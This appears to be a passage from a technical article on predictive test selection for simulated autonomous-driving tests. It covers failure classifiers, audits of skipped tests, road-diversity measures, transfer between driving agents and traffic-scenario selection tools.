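| Simulation time for the initial runs | 70 hours | 45 minutes |
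| Time saved per six-hour session | 2.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Sessions to pay back | 33 | Less than one |

Even the 45 minutes add little overhead, because the initial runs find failures too. Retraining takes well under a second each time, so doing it after every one of the 378 runs would take about a minute in total.

The pre-trained model finds nine more failures per session, about as many as random generation finds in 17 minutes. At that rate, it would take about 250 sessions, or two months of continuous testing, to make up for its additional 69 hours of training runs, and the nine failures may be due to chance. A team without a record therefore has good reason to start with a small one. The main argument for a larger record is the retrained model's lower recall.

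### Predictive selection in ordinary software

Software companies use similar selectors on a much larger scale, usually to predict which tests a code change will break. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes one at T-Technologies for a mobile app's user-interface tests. Only about 0.8% of the test results in the dataset were failures. The model ranks the tests by predicted chance of failure, and the team chooses how many to run.

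| Tests run | Failures found | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 202 minutes |
| Top 15% | 95% | 36 minutes |
| Top 0.8% | 26% | 7 minutes |

Running the top 15% of tests takes about 85% fewer safe runs than random selection would need to find as many failures. The reduction is about 60% for logistic regression in the SDC-Scissor pools.

T-Technologies gets new labelled training data as a by-product of the tests it still runs every night. The nightly runs also catch failures that the selector missed during the day, so a missed failure is usually found less than a day late. The company still has to pay for these runs, which limits the saving. Plyusnin and colleagues found that the model could go up to six months without retraining and lose little accuracy, but they retrain it every two weeks because new parts of the app have no history.

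Prediction time mattered more there than for SDC-Scissor. A version of the model that also analysed the code raised recall from 39% to 72% in offline tests, but increased prediction time from 22 seconds to 420. The company wanted predictions in under a minute and didn't deploy that version. In driving tests, 420 seconds is about as long as eight safe runs. A predictor that slow could still save time overall in the 5% pool, where a search saves 3,422 seconds, but not in the 70% pool.

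In the deployment, testing with the new selector at first took longer than with the company's previous method, even though it ran fewer tests. One reason was that the company reruns failing tests several times to confirm the result, and a good selector picks more failing tests. Reruns would also add time to driving tests if the team repeated each failure to check for flakiness. With two extra runs per failure, ten failures would add about 760 seconds to a search. Random selection would need the same extra time for the same ten failures, so the seconds saved wouldn't change, but the saving in the 5% pool would fall from 40% to 37% of the total time.

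Google runs a selector alongside its full test cycles to find faults sooner. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that running 25% of the test and build targets caught 85% of the changes that broke something, compared with 56% for a random 25%. The median time to detect such a change fell from 107 minutes to 37. Random selection catches as many as it does because one bad change can break many targets, and running any one of them is enough to catch it.

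Kondareddy and colleagues require predictions to use fewer resources than running more tests would, so they use decision trees and simple information about each change. Maintaining the model at Google also means discarding old data. The model worked best with three weeks of history, and adding a fourth and fifth week made it slightly worse.

Both companies had a long record of results to train on. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) addresses the cold-start problem, where a project has no such record. Its method uses how the tests and the code have changed together in the past to identify which tests matter to a code change. A newly generated road has no change history, so a driving tester who starts without past results still has to simulate some roads first.

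## Checking the tests that were skipped

A skipped test produces no result, so the tester can't see whether the selector was right to skip it. Two selectors can have the same precision even if one misses a tenth of the failures and the other misses half. The tester can find out which one misses more only by running some of the skipped tests.

### How many skipped tests would have failed?

In a pool of N tests, the selector skips (1 − r)πN unsafe tests and (1 − f)(1 − π)N safe ones. The unsafe share among the skipped tests is therefore:

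(1 − r)π / ((1 − r)π + (1 − f)(1 − π))

The table uses the rates from the earlier worked example, r = 0.80 and f = 0.32. The last column comes from the fixed-size experiment by Birchler and colleagues, who already had results for the tests that the selector skipped.

| Unsafe share of the pool | Failures missed per 1,000 tests in the pool | Unsafe share of skipped tests, calculated | Unsafe share of skipped tests, measured |
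|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1.5% | 1.8% (10 of 559) |
| 30% | 60 | 11% | – |
| 50% | 100 | 23% | – |
| 70% | 140 | 41% | 37% (48 of 129) |

Only the 70% row tests the formula, because the two rates came from the 5% pool.

The selector misses a fifth of the failures in every row, but the share of skipped tests that would have failed rises with the failure rate, from about one in 66 in the 5% pool to two in five in the 70% pool. A "safe" prediction is therefore least reliable where failures are common, which is also where skipping saves the fewest runs.

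The quality of the classifier matters too. For logistic regression, the published precision of the "safe" predictions implies that 7% of the skipped tests were unsafe for the cautious BeamNG.AI driver, compared with 26% of all its tests. For Driver.AI, the figures were 15% and 19%, so skipping the tests the classifier called safe was only slightly better than skipping at random. For the reckless driver, 80% of the skipped tests would have failed.

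### Auditing a random sample

A tester can estimate the unsafe share with an audit:

1. Keep a list of every test the selector skips.
2. Draw a sample from the list at random, so that each skipped test has the same chance of inclusion.
3. Run the whole sample with the same car, settings and lane rule as the flagged tests.
4. Divide the number of failures by the number of tests in the sample.

Picking the skipped roads that look most dangerous may find more failures, but it would overstate the unsafe share of the rest.

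If an audit of n randomly chosen skipped tests finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of skipped tests that are unsafe is about 3/n. When a fraction p is unsafe, the chance that all n tests pass is about (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. For 100 tests, the bound is about 3%, which means that if the true share were higher, all 100 would pass less than one time in 20. Each failure found raises the bound, to about 4.7/n for one, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three.

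If 76 (5%) of a pool of 1,524 tests are unsafe, a selector with the same rates as before flags 524 tests, including 61 unsafe ones, and skips 1,000, including 15 unsafe ones. The tester, who doesn't know about those 15, audits 100 of the skipped tests. The audit will find 1.5 unsafe tests on average, but it has about a 20% chance of finding none.

If the audit finds no unsafe tests, the 3/n rule still allows for up to 30 among the 1,000 skipped, and an exact calculation for a list of this size allows for up to 28. The selected tests had already revealed 61 failures, so if the selector missed 28, its recall was only 61/89, or 69%. When failures are rare in the whole pool, only a small share of the skipped tests will be unsafe even if the selector is poor, so a tester should convert the audit's result into recall before judging it.

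At 50 seconds per run, the audit's 100 runs take about 83 minutes. Without the audit, the selector finds 61 failures in 524 runs. Random selection would need about 1,220 runs to find that many, so the selector needs 57% fewer. With the audit, the tester makes 624 runs and finds 62.5 failures on average. Random selection would need about 1,250 runs for that many, so the reduction falls to 50%.

A much smaller audit is enough to reveal that many of the skipped tests are unsafe. In the 70% pool, where 41% of the skipped tests are unsafe, ten chosen at random would all pass only about 0.5% of the time. A tester could start by running ten skipped tests, stop skipping tests if several fail, and otherwise run ten more each night. The nightly samples can be combined as long as the car, the selector and the source of the roads stay the same.

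In the six-hour experiment, every rejected road was later run. About 19% of the pre-trained model's rejected roads were unsafe, as were 30% of the retrained model's, compared with 41% of the roads in random generation. Running all 588 of the retrained model's rejected roads would take about seven and a half hours, longer than the experiment. A random sample of 60 would have taken about 46 minutes. If 18 of those had failed, matching the 30% rate, the estimated unsafe share would have been between 20% and 43%. Even that imprecise estimate would have been enough to show that the model was missing many failures.

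Sampling works less well when failures are extremely rare. In offline tests of the selector at T-Technologies, Plyusnin and colleagues found that running 15% of the tests caught 97% of the failing ones. Only about 0.8% of all results were failures, so roughly one skipped test in 3,500 would have failed. An audit of 100 skipped tests would almost always find no failures, and the tester would need about 10,000 runs without a failure to confirm a share that low. The company instead checks the skipped tests by running the full set every night.

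### Failures and faults

An audit counts missed failures, but developers repair faults, and one fault can cause many failures. For example, 50 failures on tight left-hand bends after a long straight may all come from the driving agent braking too late. Missing 10 of them does little harm if the other 40 lead the developer to that fault.

Recall doesn't show how many faults the selector misses. Roads that expose the same fault tend to look alike, so a classifier is likely to make the same prediction for all of them. If a fault caused three failures and the selector had an independent 80% chance of flagging each one, it would miss all three less than 1% of the time. When the predictions are correlated, it would miss all three more often. If five faults each cause the same number of failures, a selector with 80% recall could find some failures from every fault, or every failure from four faults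 and none from the fifth.

Researchers who study traffic scenarios group failures by what happened during the run. *Dynasto* (2026), which describes a test generator, counts very similar failures as one, using a similarity threshold based on about 100 hand-sorted scenarios. It then groups the remaining failures by events, such as a car cutting in from the side, because two cut-in failures with slightly different sideways positions can look distinct in the raw data.

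*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares failures by their causes, so two failures don't count as different just because one includes a car in the opposite lane that has no effect on the test car. It measures diversity using combinations of the scene, the test car's action and the resulting violation. With this measure, the paper's tool increased the diversity of violations by 134% on Apollo, Baidu's driving system.

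Both methods need a recording of the failure. They can show whether the flagged tests keep exposing the same weakness, but they can't be used on the skipped tests, for which a tester has only the shape of the road.

### Measuring the variety of the roads

Researchers compare roads in many ways, such as by the area between their curves, their sequences of angles or the segments they share. The 2025 competition and DRVN, one of its entrants, used curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. A straight road has a curvature of 0, a bend with a 40-metre radius has 0.025 and one with a 7-metre radius has about 0.14. A curvature profile lists these values at regular points along the road. The Euclidean distance between two profiles is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding values.

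Take three very short profiles:

| Road | Curvature profile |
|---|---|
| A, early bend | 0, 0.14, 0, 0 |
| B, late bend | 0, 0, 0.14, 0 |
| C, straight | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The distance is 0.20 between A and B but 0.14 between A and C, so moving the bend counts as a bigger change than removing it. Dynamic time warping, another common method, stretches two sequences to line up similar parts before comparing them. For these profiles, it would treat A and B as identical, although the car reaches the later bend at a higher speed.

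DRVN uses Euclidean distance to vary its selection. It picks one likely failure at random and then adds others whose distance exceeds 0.9, a threshold that Bartlett and colleagues call arbitrary. As they describe it, DRVN compares each candidate with the starting road. If it makes no other comparison, it could select two nearly identical roads that both differ from the first.

Klikovits, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, describe what a good measure of diversity across a set of test roads should do. Adding a road should never lower the score, and adding an exact copy should leave it unchanged. The measure should also be much faster to compute than running the tests, and a new road shouldn't require recalculating the score from scratch.

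The 2025 competition's measure, the mean curvature of the selected roads, fails the first two requirements. For example, a set of two roads with mean curvatures of 0.06 and 0.02 scores 0.04. Adding a copy of the first road raises the score to 0.047, and adding a copy of the second instead lowers it to 0.033.

Birchler and colleagues found no clear indication that this measure differed between the tools. Random selection averaged 0.039, DRVN 0.040, ITS4SDC 0.036 and CertiFail 0.030. Over 36 test suites, the gap between CertiFail and random selection is unlikely to be chance. It shows that CertiFail chose gentler roads, but it doesn't show that they were more alike. The lack of a clear difference between the tools is therefore weak evidence that selected sets are as varied as random ones.

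The 2026 competitions provide no further evidence on this point. Aryan and colleagues report only how early the failures come and how long the tools take, so a tool can put fifty similar hairpins first without scoring worse.

There is better evidence that varied roads are worth having. The full study by Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026), which has the same title as the 2022 plan, used 53 measures, more than 97,000 roads and two driving agents. Sets of more varied roads produced more varied driving. The strongest correlation, 0.95, came from a feature map. This is a grid that places each road by features such as smoothness and complexity, and treats roads in the same square as similar.

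This result is limited evidence about selectors for two reasons. The study used sets of various sizes, and a larger set usually contains more kinds of road and more kinds of driving, so size alone may explain part of the correlation. The study also recommends adding up the distances between all pairs of roads, but duplicates can increase that total. If two roads are 1 unit apart, adding a copy of either raises the total from 1 to 2. This may matter little in a random set, but a selector that favours one kind of bend could score well by choosing it repeatedly.

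A tester can also plot the flagged and skipped roads on the same feature map to find squares that contain only skipped roads. If there are 12 such squares, running one road from each takes about ten minutes and could reveal a kind of failure that the selector always misses. The tester should keep these runs separate from the random audit, because a road in a nearly empty square is more likely to be chosen than one in a crowded square.

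A method presented at SANER 2026, a software engineering conference, accounts for variety when selecting tests. It groups similar roads, picks representatives from each group, and ranks roads by their geometry, driving difficulty and past failures. In an evaluation in the Udacity driving simulator, it greatly reduced redundancy without reducing variety.

### What safe runs are worth

The argument for skipping safe tests is that running a test the car passes wastes time. Birchler and colleagues start from a more modest claim, that some tests add more to confidence in the car than others. Klikovits and colleagues note that this confidence can grow when the car passes every test on a varied set of roads.

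Passing tests matter most after a change to the driving software. A developer who adjusts the steering wants to know that the car still handles the roads it handled before. A selector trained on earlier runs predicts that those roads are safe and skips them, so it may miss failures that the change has caused there.

Safe runs are also necessary for estimating how often the car fails. In the pool of 1,524 tests, 61 of the 524 flagged tests (11.6%) fail, more than twice the true rate of 5%. The selector chose those tests because they looked likely to fail, so their failure rate depends on the selection as well as on the car.

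The weights used for retraining on rejected roads can also correct this. Each result counts as 1 divided by the test's chance of selection. In the invented pool of 100 roads from the first section, the selector flags 40 roads, and 16 of them fail. The tester also runs 15 of the 60 skipped roads, chosen at random, and one fails.

| | Chance of selection | Weight | Tests run | Failures | Weighted tests | Weighted failures |
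|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 1 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 16 |
| Skipped | 1/4 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 60 | 4 |
| Total | | | 55 | 17 | 100 | 20 |

The raw failure rate is 17 out of 55, or 31%. The weighted rate is 20%, which happens to equal the true rate. The weighted rate would have been 16% with no failures in the audit and 24% with two. A smaller audit gives each failure a larger weight and makes the estimate less stable.

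Without an audit, the skipped roads have no chance of selection and their weight would be 1/0. No other calculation can determine the true failure rate from the 40 flagged runs, because anywhere from none to all 60 of the skipped roads could be unsafe. The rate could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 76%, and running more flagged tests doesn't help. Every road needs some chance of selection, which a fixed cut-off doesn't provide, and neither does a ranking if the tester always stops at the same position.

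Even a correct estimate applies only to the pool. Generators often search for difficult roads, so a 20% failure rate in the pool is weak evidence about ordinary driving. To measure performance on real roads, the tester needs to know how common each situation is. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a framework that balances everyday driving against safety-critical events, then compares automated vehicles with average human drivers on a small set of cases. The framework's developers report that a small set can measure performance reliably if they choose the cases strategically, which a selector that picks only likely failures doesn't do.

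The usual reply to this objection is that test selection is meant to find faults, not to estimate safety. That is true of SDC-Scissor, whose experiments measure failures found and time spent. A developer looking for a fault to repair needs a road on which the car fails, not an unbiased failure rate. The objection does apply when someone uses the same runs as evidence that the car is safe, or counts the skipped tests as passes.

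A tester can use one set of runs both to find failures and to estimate the failure rate. In the pool of 1,524 tests, a tester who ran the 524 flagged tests and audited 100 of the skipped ones could estimate the failure rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Choosing all 624 tests at random would narrow that to about 1.3 points, but would find only about 31 failures instead of 62.

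## Reusing a selector when the car, the simulator or the kind of scenario changes

An audit's result applies only to the car that drove the audited roads. Developers keep changing the driving software, and they may move to another simulator or add traffic to the tests. Each change can alter which tests are unsafe, so a selector that worked well last month may now skip many failures.

### Training on one driver and testing on another

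Birchler and colleagues tested how well a classifier trained on one of their two driving agents works on the other. They trained four classifiers on the moderate BeamNG.AI driver and tested them on Driver.AI, then did the reverse, and then combined the two datasets. Both agents drove the same roads. The last row of the table gives the accuracy of always predicting a pass, calculated from the share of unsafe tests in each dataset.

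| Classifier | Trained on BeamNG.AI, tested on Driver.AI | Trained on Driver.AI, tested on BeamNG.AI | Trained and tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| J48 decision tree | 46% | 44% | 53% |
| Naive Bayes | 56% | 35% | 49% |
| Logistic regression | 45% | 45% | 60% |
| Random forest | 44% | 43% | 56% |
| Predict a pass every time | 81% | 55% | 68% |

Accuracy is a weak measure here because Driver.AI passed 81% of its tests. A rule that predicts every test will pass finds no failures, but it is 81% accurate, which beats every classifier in the table and the classifiers trained on Driver.AI itself, which averaged 49.1%. Birchler and colleagues note that the BeamNG.AI classifiers did only slightly worse on Driver.AI, at 47.8%, but this is not evidence of successful transfer because both sets of classifiers performed poorly.

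Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the drivers differ. Suppose the tyres can hold the car on a bend of 15-metre radius at up to about 37 km/h. A driver that brakes to 33 km/h gets round, and one that arrives at 45 km/h slides off. A classifier that receives only the road features has to make the same prediction for both drivers, because the road is the same.

BeamNG.AI failed on 45% of the roads and Driver.AI on 19%, so their results differed on at least 26% of the roads. Even a perfect list of BeamNG.AI's failures would therefore predict Driver.AI's results with at most 74% accuracy, or about 53% if the two drivers' failures were unrelated.

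Combining the datasets creates a similar problem, because many roads then appear twice with opposite labels. Adding the driving agent as an input would let the classifier learn a separate rule for each agent. Birchler and colleagues don't mention doing this, and their classifiers averaged about 55% on the combined dataset, compared with 58.5% across the two separate ones.

The transferred classifiers did worse than these limits can explain. Flagging BeamNG.AI's tests at random would give an accuracy between 45% and 55%, depending on how many are flagged. Naive Bayes scored 35%, so reversing its predictions would have raised its accuracy to 65%. Transfer from BeamNG.AI to Driver.AI also seems to have done worse than random flagging. The random forest trained on BeamNG.AI labelled about 46% of BeamNG.AI's test roads unsafe. Flagging the same share of Driver.AI's tests at random would give an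 accuracy of about 53%, but the forest scored 44%.

One explanation is that the two drivers fail on opposite kinds of road. Driver.AI slows down for tight bends, so its failures may occur mostly on roads that BeamNG.AI finds easy. Another is that the moderate driver's "safe" and "unsafe" labels are swapped, as its published scores suggested. If the swap also affected this experiment, the 35% to 45% in the middle column should be 55% to 65%, and some knowledge transfers between drivers. The dataset is public, so someone could check the labels and repeat the test.

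### When the driving software has a new version

A selector may transfer better between two versions of one driving agent than between BeamNG.AI and Driver.AI, because the two versions usually have more in common. Birchler and colleagues couldn't measure this because neither agent had an earlier version. They plan to repeat their experiments when new versions appear. The evaluations of the traffic-scenario tools described below don't compare successive versions of a driving agent either.

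A tester therefore has to check each new version. The precision of the flagged tests takes no extra work to calculate, but it is a poor warning sign because it falls both when the selector gets worse and when the car gets better. In this invented example, the tester simulates the same 200 random roads with each version, including roads that the selector would skip.

| | Unsafe roads | Unsafe roads flagged | Safe roads flagged | Precision | Recall | Safe runs avoided |
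|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 48 | 45 of 140 | 52% | 80% | 60% |
| Update A | 20 | 16 | 58 of 180 | 22% | 80% | 60% |
| Update B | 60 | 36 | 63 of 140 | 36% | 60% | 25% |

Update A removes two-thirds of the failures. The selector still separates safe roads from unsafe ones as well as before, but its precision falls because fewer roads are unsafe. With update B, the car fails as often as it used to, but partly on different roads. The selector therefore separates safe roads from unsafe ones less well, even though its precision falls less than with update A.

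A sample of this size can detect only large changes in recall. With 60 unsafe roads, the 95% range for a recall of 60% is roughly 47% to 71%, which excludes the old 80%. With 20 unsafe roads, the range for a recall of 80% is roughly 58% to 92%. The 200 roads have to stay out of the training data.

Whether to retrain depends on how long the new version will last. In a pool where 30% of the tests are unsafe, a random search for ten failures would run about 23 safe tests, at 50 seconds each. A selector that avoids 25% of those safe tests saves about 290 seconds, and one that avoids 60% saves about 700. If retraining raises the share from 25% to 60%, it saves about 410 more seconds per search. If it needs 500 new runs, or about six and a half hours of simulation, the tester recovers that time after 57 searches.

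A team that expects to replace the car's current version after 20 searches shouldn't simulate 500 roads just to train the selector. It can still retrain the selector on the flagged and audited tests it runs anyway. Results from the old version remain useful if most of the sampled roads keep their labels under the new one. A different simulator changes the physics as well as the vehicle, so the tester should expect to start a new record of test results.

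Regression testing also has an advantage over testing new roads, because the tester has logs of the roads an earlier version has driven. Suppose the old version passed two roads at a tolerance of 0.5, with 5% of the car outside the lane on the first and 45% on the second. A small change to the steering is more likely to cause a failure on the second road, although both are labelled as passes.

This gives driving data a legitimate use in selection. A test across versions would use the old version's log to predict the new version's result, whereas Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues used data from the same run whose result they predicted. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ali, Stocco and colleagues, SANER 2026) already groups roads partly by recorded driving behaviour. Those groups would also need checking after an update, because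 the new version may drive the same roads differently.

### What replaces road features in traffic

On an empty road, the test result depends mostly on the road's shape and the driver's settings. At a junction, it also depends on the positions and speeds of other road users, the state of the traffic lights, and how well the car can detect them in the current weather.

A list of these values isn't enough, because danger often depends on a combination of them. Suppose the test car is 40 metres from a crossing point and travelling at 10 m/s, so it arrives after four seconds. Another car is 60 metres away. At 15 m/s, it also arrives after four seconds, and the two may collide. At 10 m/s it arrives two seconds later, and at 20 m/s one second earlier. Danger therefore has a simpler relationship with the difference in arrival times than with the second car's speed.

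The number of road users also varies between scenarios, but most of the classifiers used for lane keeping need a fixed number of inputs. A tester could describe only the nearest few road users, or use summaries such as the smallest difference in arrival times. Either choice can leave out the vehicle that matters. The test car may brake or change lanes in response to other road users, so any arrival time calculated before the run is an estimate.

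The labels are also less reliable, because results often changed between repeated runs in CARLA. A classifier for traffic scenarios may need several runs of each training scenario, which makes the record take longer to build. The tools below mostly avoid this problem by starting from scenarios that a car has already driven.

### Choosing among recorded traffic scenarios

In *Search-Based Selection and Prioritization of Test Scenarios for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed SPECTRE to use an older software version's test results to choose tests for a new version. They collected 60,000 distinct scenarios by running Apollo 5.0, a version of Baidu's driving system, in the LGSVL simulator. Nineteen properties describe each scenario, five about the test car, such as its speed, and 14 about its surroundings, such as pedestrians and weather.

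SPECTRE looks for a set of scenarios with many collisions and near-collisions, difficult conditions and much variety, then puts the most valuable first. It measures how close the car came to a collision by comparing its distance to an obstacle with a safe distance. If the safe distance is 20 metres and the car comes within 5 metres, the score is (20 − 5)/20, or 0.75.

Lu and colleagues compared five evolutionary algorithms for this search. The best one took about 18 minutes to choose 1,000 scenarios and 126 minutes to choose 8,000. They judged each algorithm by how close it came to the best known trade-offs between the goals, not by how many failures the chosen scenarios found in a later version. All the data came from Apollo 5.0, so the study did not test SPECTRE's main purpose. They note that developers must keep updating the stored values as they test newer versions.

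Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems*, took a different approach that needs no record of failures. Developers often check an update by replaying the sensor data from an old drive and comparing the new software's output with the old output. Much of a recording may show the same situation, such as ten minutes in one motorway lane. Their tool, STRaP, shortens the recording in four steps:

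1. It converts each moment into a list of codes for the objects present and their properties, such as a pedestrian crossing or a red traffic light.
2. It smooths out brief glitches and cuts the recording wherever the codes change.
3. It keeps about the first three seconds of each segment and drops segments with the same codes as an earlier one.
4. It ranks the remaining segments so that those with many objects, or rare ones, come first.

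Deng and colleagues tested STRaP on Apollo 5.0 with recordings from three maps in the SVL simulator. It cut replay time by 34% to 77%, depending on the map and the software module under test. To imitate faulty updates, they altered the code in nine source files for each of four modules. On average, the shortened recordings revealed 98.8% of the faults that the full recordings revealed. The lowest figure was 92.3%, for traffic-light detection on the most complex map.

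These are large savings for few missed faults, but the recordings lasted only 73 to 96 seconds each. STRaP also replays an extra second before each segment to initialise Apollo, and the published reductions may not include this time. If a 90-second recording were reduced to ten three-second segments, replaying them would take 40 seconds with the extra time, a saving of 56% instead of 67%.

The measure of a fault is also specific to replay. Deng and colleagues counted a fault when more than 10% of the output frames differed from the original, because repeated runs of unchanged code differed by up to 10%. A real update may change the output on purpose, so a developer would have to separate those changes from faults. Replay can't show the full consequences of a bad steering command, because the recorded traffic and camera images don't respond to it.

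STRaP's ranking helped less than its shortening. The ranking found the first fault after 1.58 segments on average and had an APFD of 0.61, about 22% higher than random order. The scene codes come from Apollo's own modules, so a pedestrian that Apollo never detected doesn't appear in them, and STRaP may discard the segment as a repeat of an empty road.

More recent work uses passing runs to find failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) describes Foresee, which searches a completed CARLA run for near misses. It looks for vehicles and pedestrians that crossed the test car's path or would have come close to it after a small change in speed or direction. It then cuts out a short scenario around each of the riskiest moments and runs variants in which the nearest road user has a different vehicle model or steering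 angle.

The evaluation covered 34,416 simulations with more than 609 failures. Foresee found 129% more failures than choosing moments at random and was 2.49 times as fast. It found 38% more failures than SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor, and was 1.42 times as fast. Combining Foresee with DriveFuzz, which searches for failures by repeatedly altering whole scenarios, increased failures found by up to 94%.

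Foresee weakens the argument that a passing run is wasted time, because a run in which two cars miss each other by half a metre gives the tester a good place to look for a collision. It doesn't replace a selector like SDC-Scissor, since it needs a full run of the scenario first.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns one failure into a set of related scenarios to rerun after a software change. The tool identifies the cause of the failure, such as a conflict between two routes. A language model then proposes changes to the weather, route or other road users that preserve that cause, and fixed rules build the scenarios. If the developers repaired only the original case, some of the variants should still fail.

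### The AICAS integration

The industrial evidence for SDC-Scissor comes from the automotive software company AICAS. AICAS tests devices that communicate over a CAN bus, the network that carries steering, braking and acceleration commands inside a car. Its testers wrote these signals by hand, and the signals often didn't resemble real driving. The testers needed one to two days to produce the equivalent of 10 to 15 SDC-Scissor tests.

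Birchler and colleagues simulated 3,559 roads, converted the recorded drives into CAN messages and sent them to the devices. Conversion and transmission took 52 seconds, or about 15 milliseconds per test. These times apparently exclude playback at normal speed, which would take about as long as the original drive.

The integration replaced slow manual work with automatic test generation. The researchers simulated every road and didn't compare a selected set with the full one, so they didn't measure any saving from selection.

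It is also unclear whether SDC-Scissor would select the right tests for AICAS. Its classifier predicts whether the simulated car will leave the lane, while AICAS needs to know whether its device handles the messages correctly. The device could mishandle an ordinary braking command even when the car stays in its lane. To train a useful selector, AICAS would have to label each test by the device's behaviour.

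### From simulated failures to real ones

A selector trained on simulated runs learns to predict what happens in the simulator. Birchler and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that simulated tests can be as effective as tests on real roads, but their own experiments didn't include a physical car. The evaluations of SPECTRE, STRaP and Foresee also used only simulation. The reported savings are therefore in finding simulated failures, and the results don't show how many of those failures a real car would have.

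The lane-keeping tests leave out conditions, such as rain, that could change the result. The simulator's weather is always sunny, and a friction coefficient of 0.8 lets a car take a bend with a 20-metre radius at up to 45 km/h. If rain lowers the coefficient to 0.5, the limit falls to 36 km/h. A car that takes the bend at 40 km/h would pass in the simulator but slide off the wet road. A selector trained on the simulated pass would skip similar roads.

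The SimFusion results showed that whether a test passes can also depend on which simulator is used, but they don't show how closely either simulator matches a real car.

Any mismatch between the simulator and the real track adds to the selector's own errors. Suppose a simulator reproduces 70% of the failures that a car has on a test track, and the selector flags 80% of those. The tester would find only 56% of the track failures, although the selector's recall measured in the simulator would be 80%.

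To measure the mismatch, a team would have to build some of the simulated roads on a track and drive them with the same software, at speeds and with safety barriers that make a failure harmless. The sample should include roads where the car passed the test in simulation. Driving only the roads where it failed would show how many of those failures are real, but wouldn't reveal failures that don't occur in simulation.
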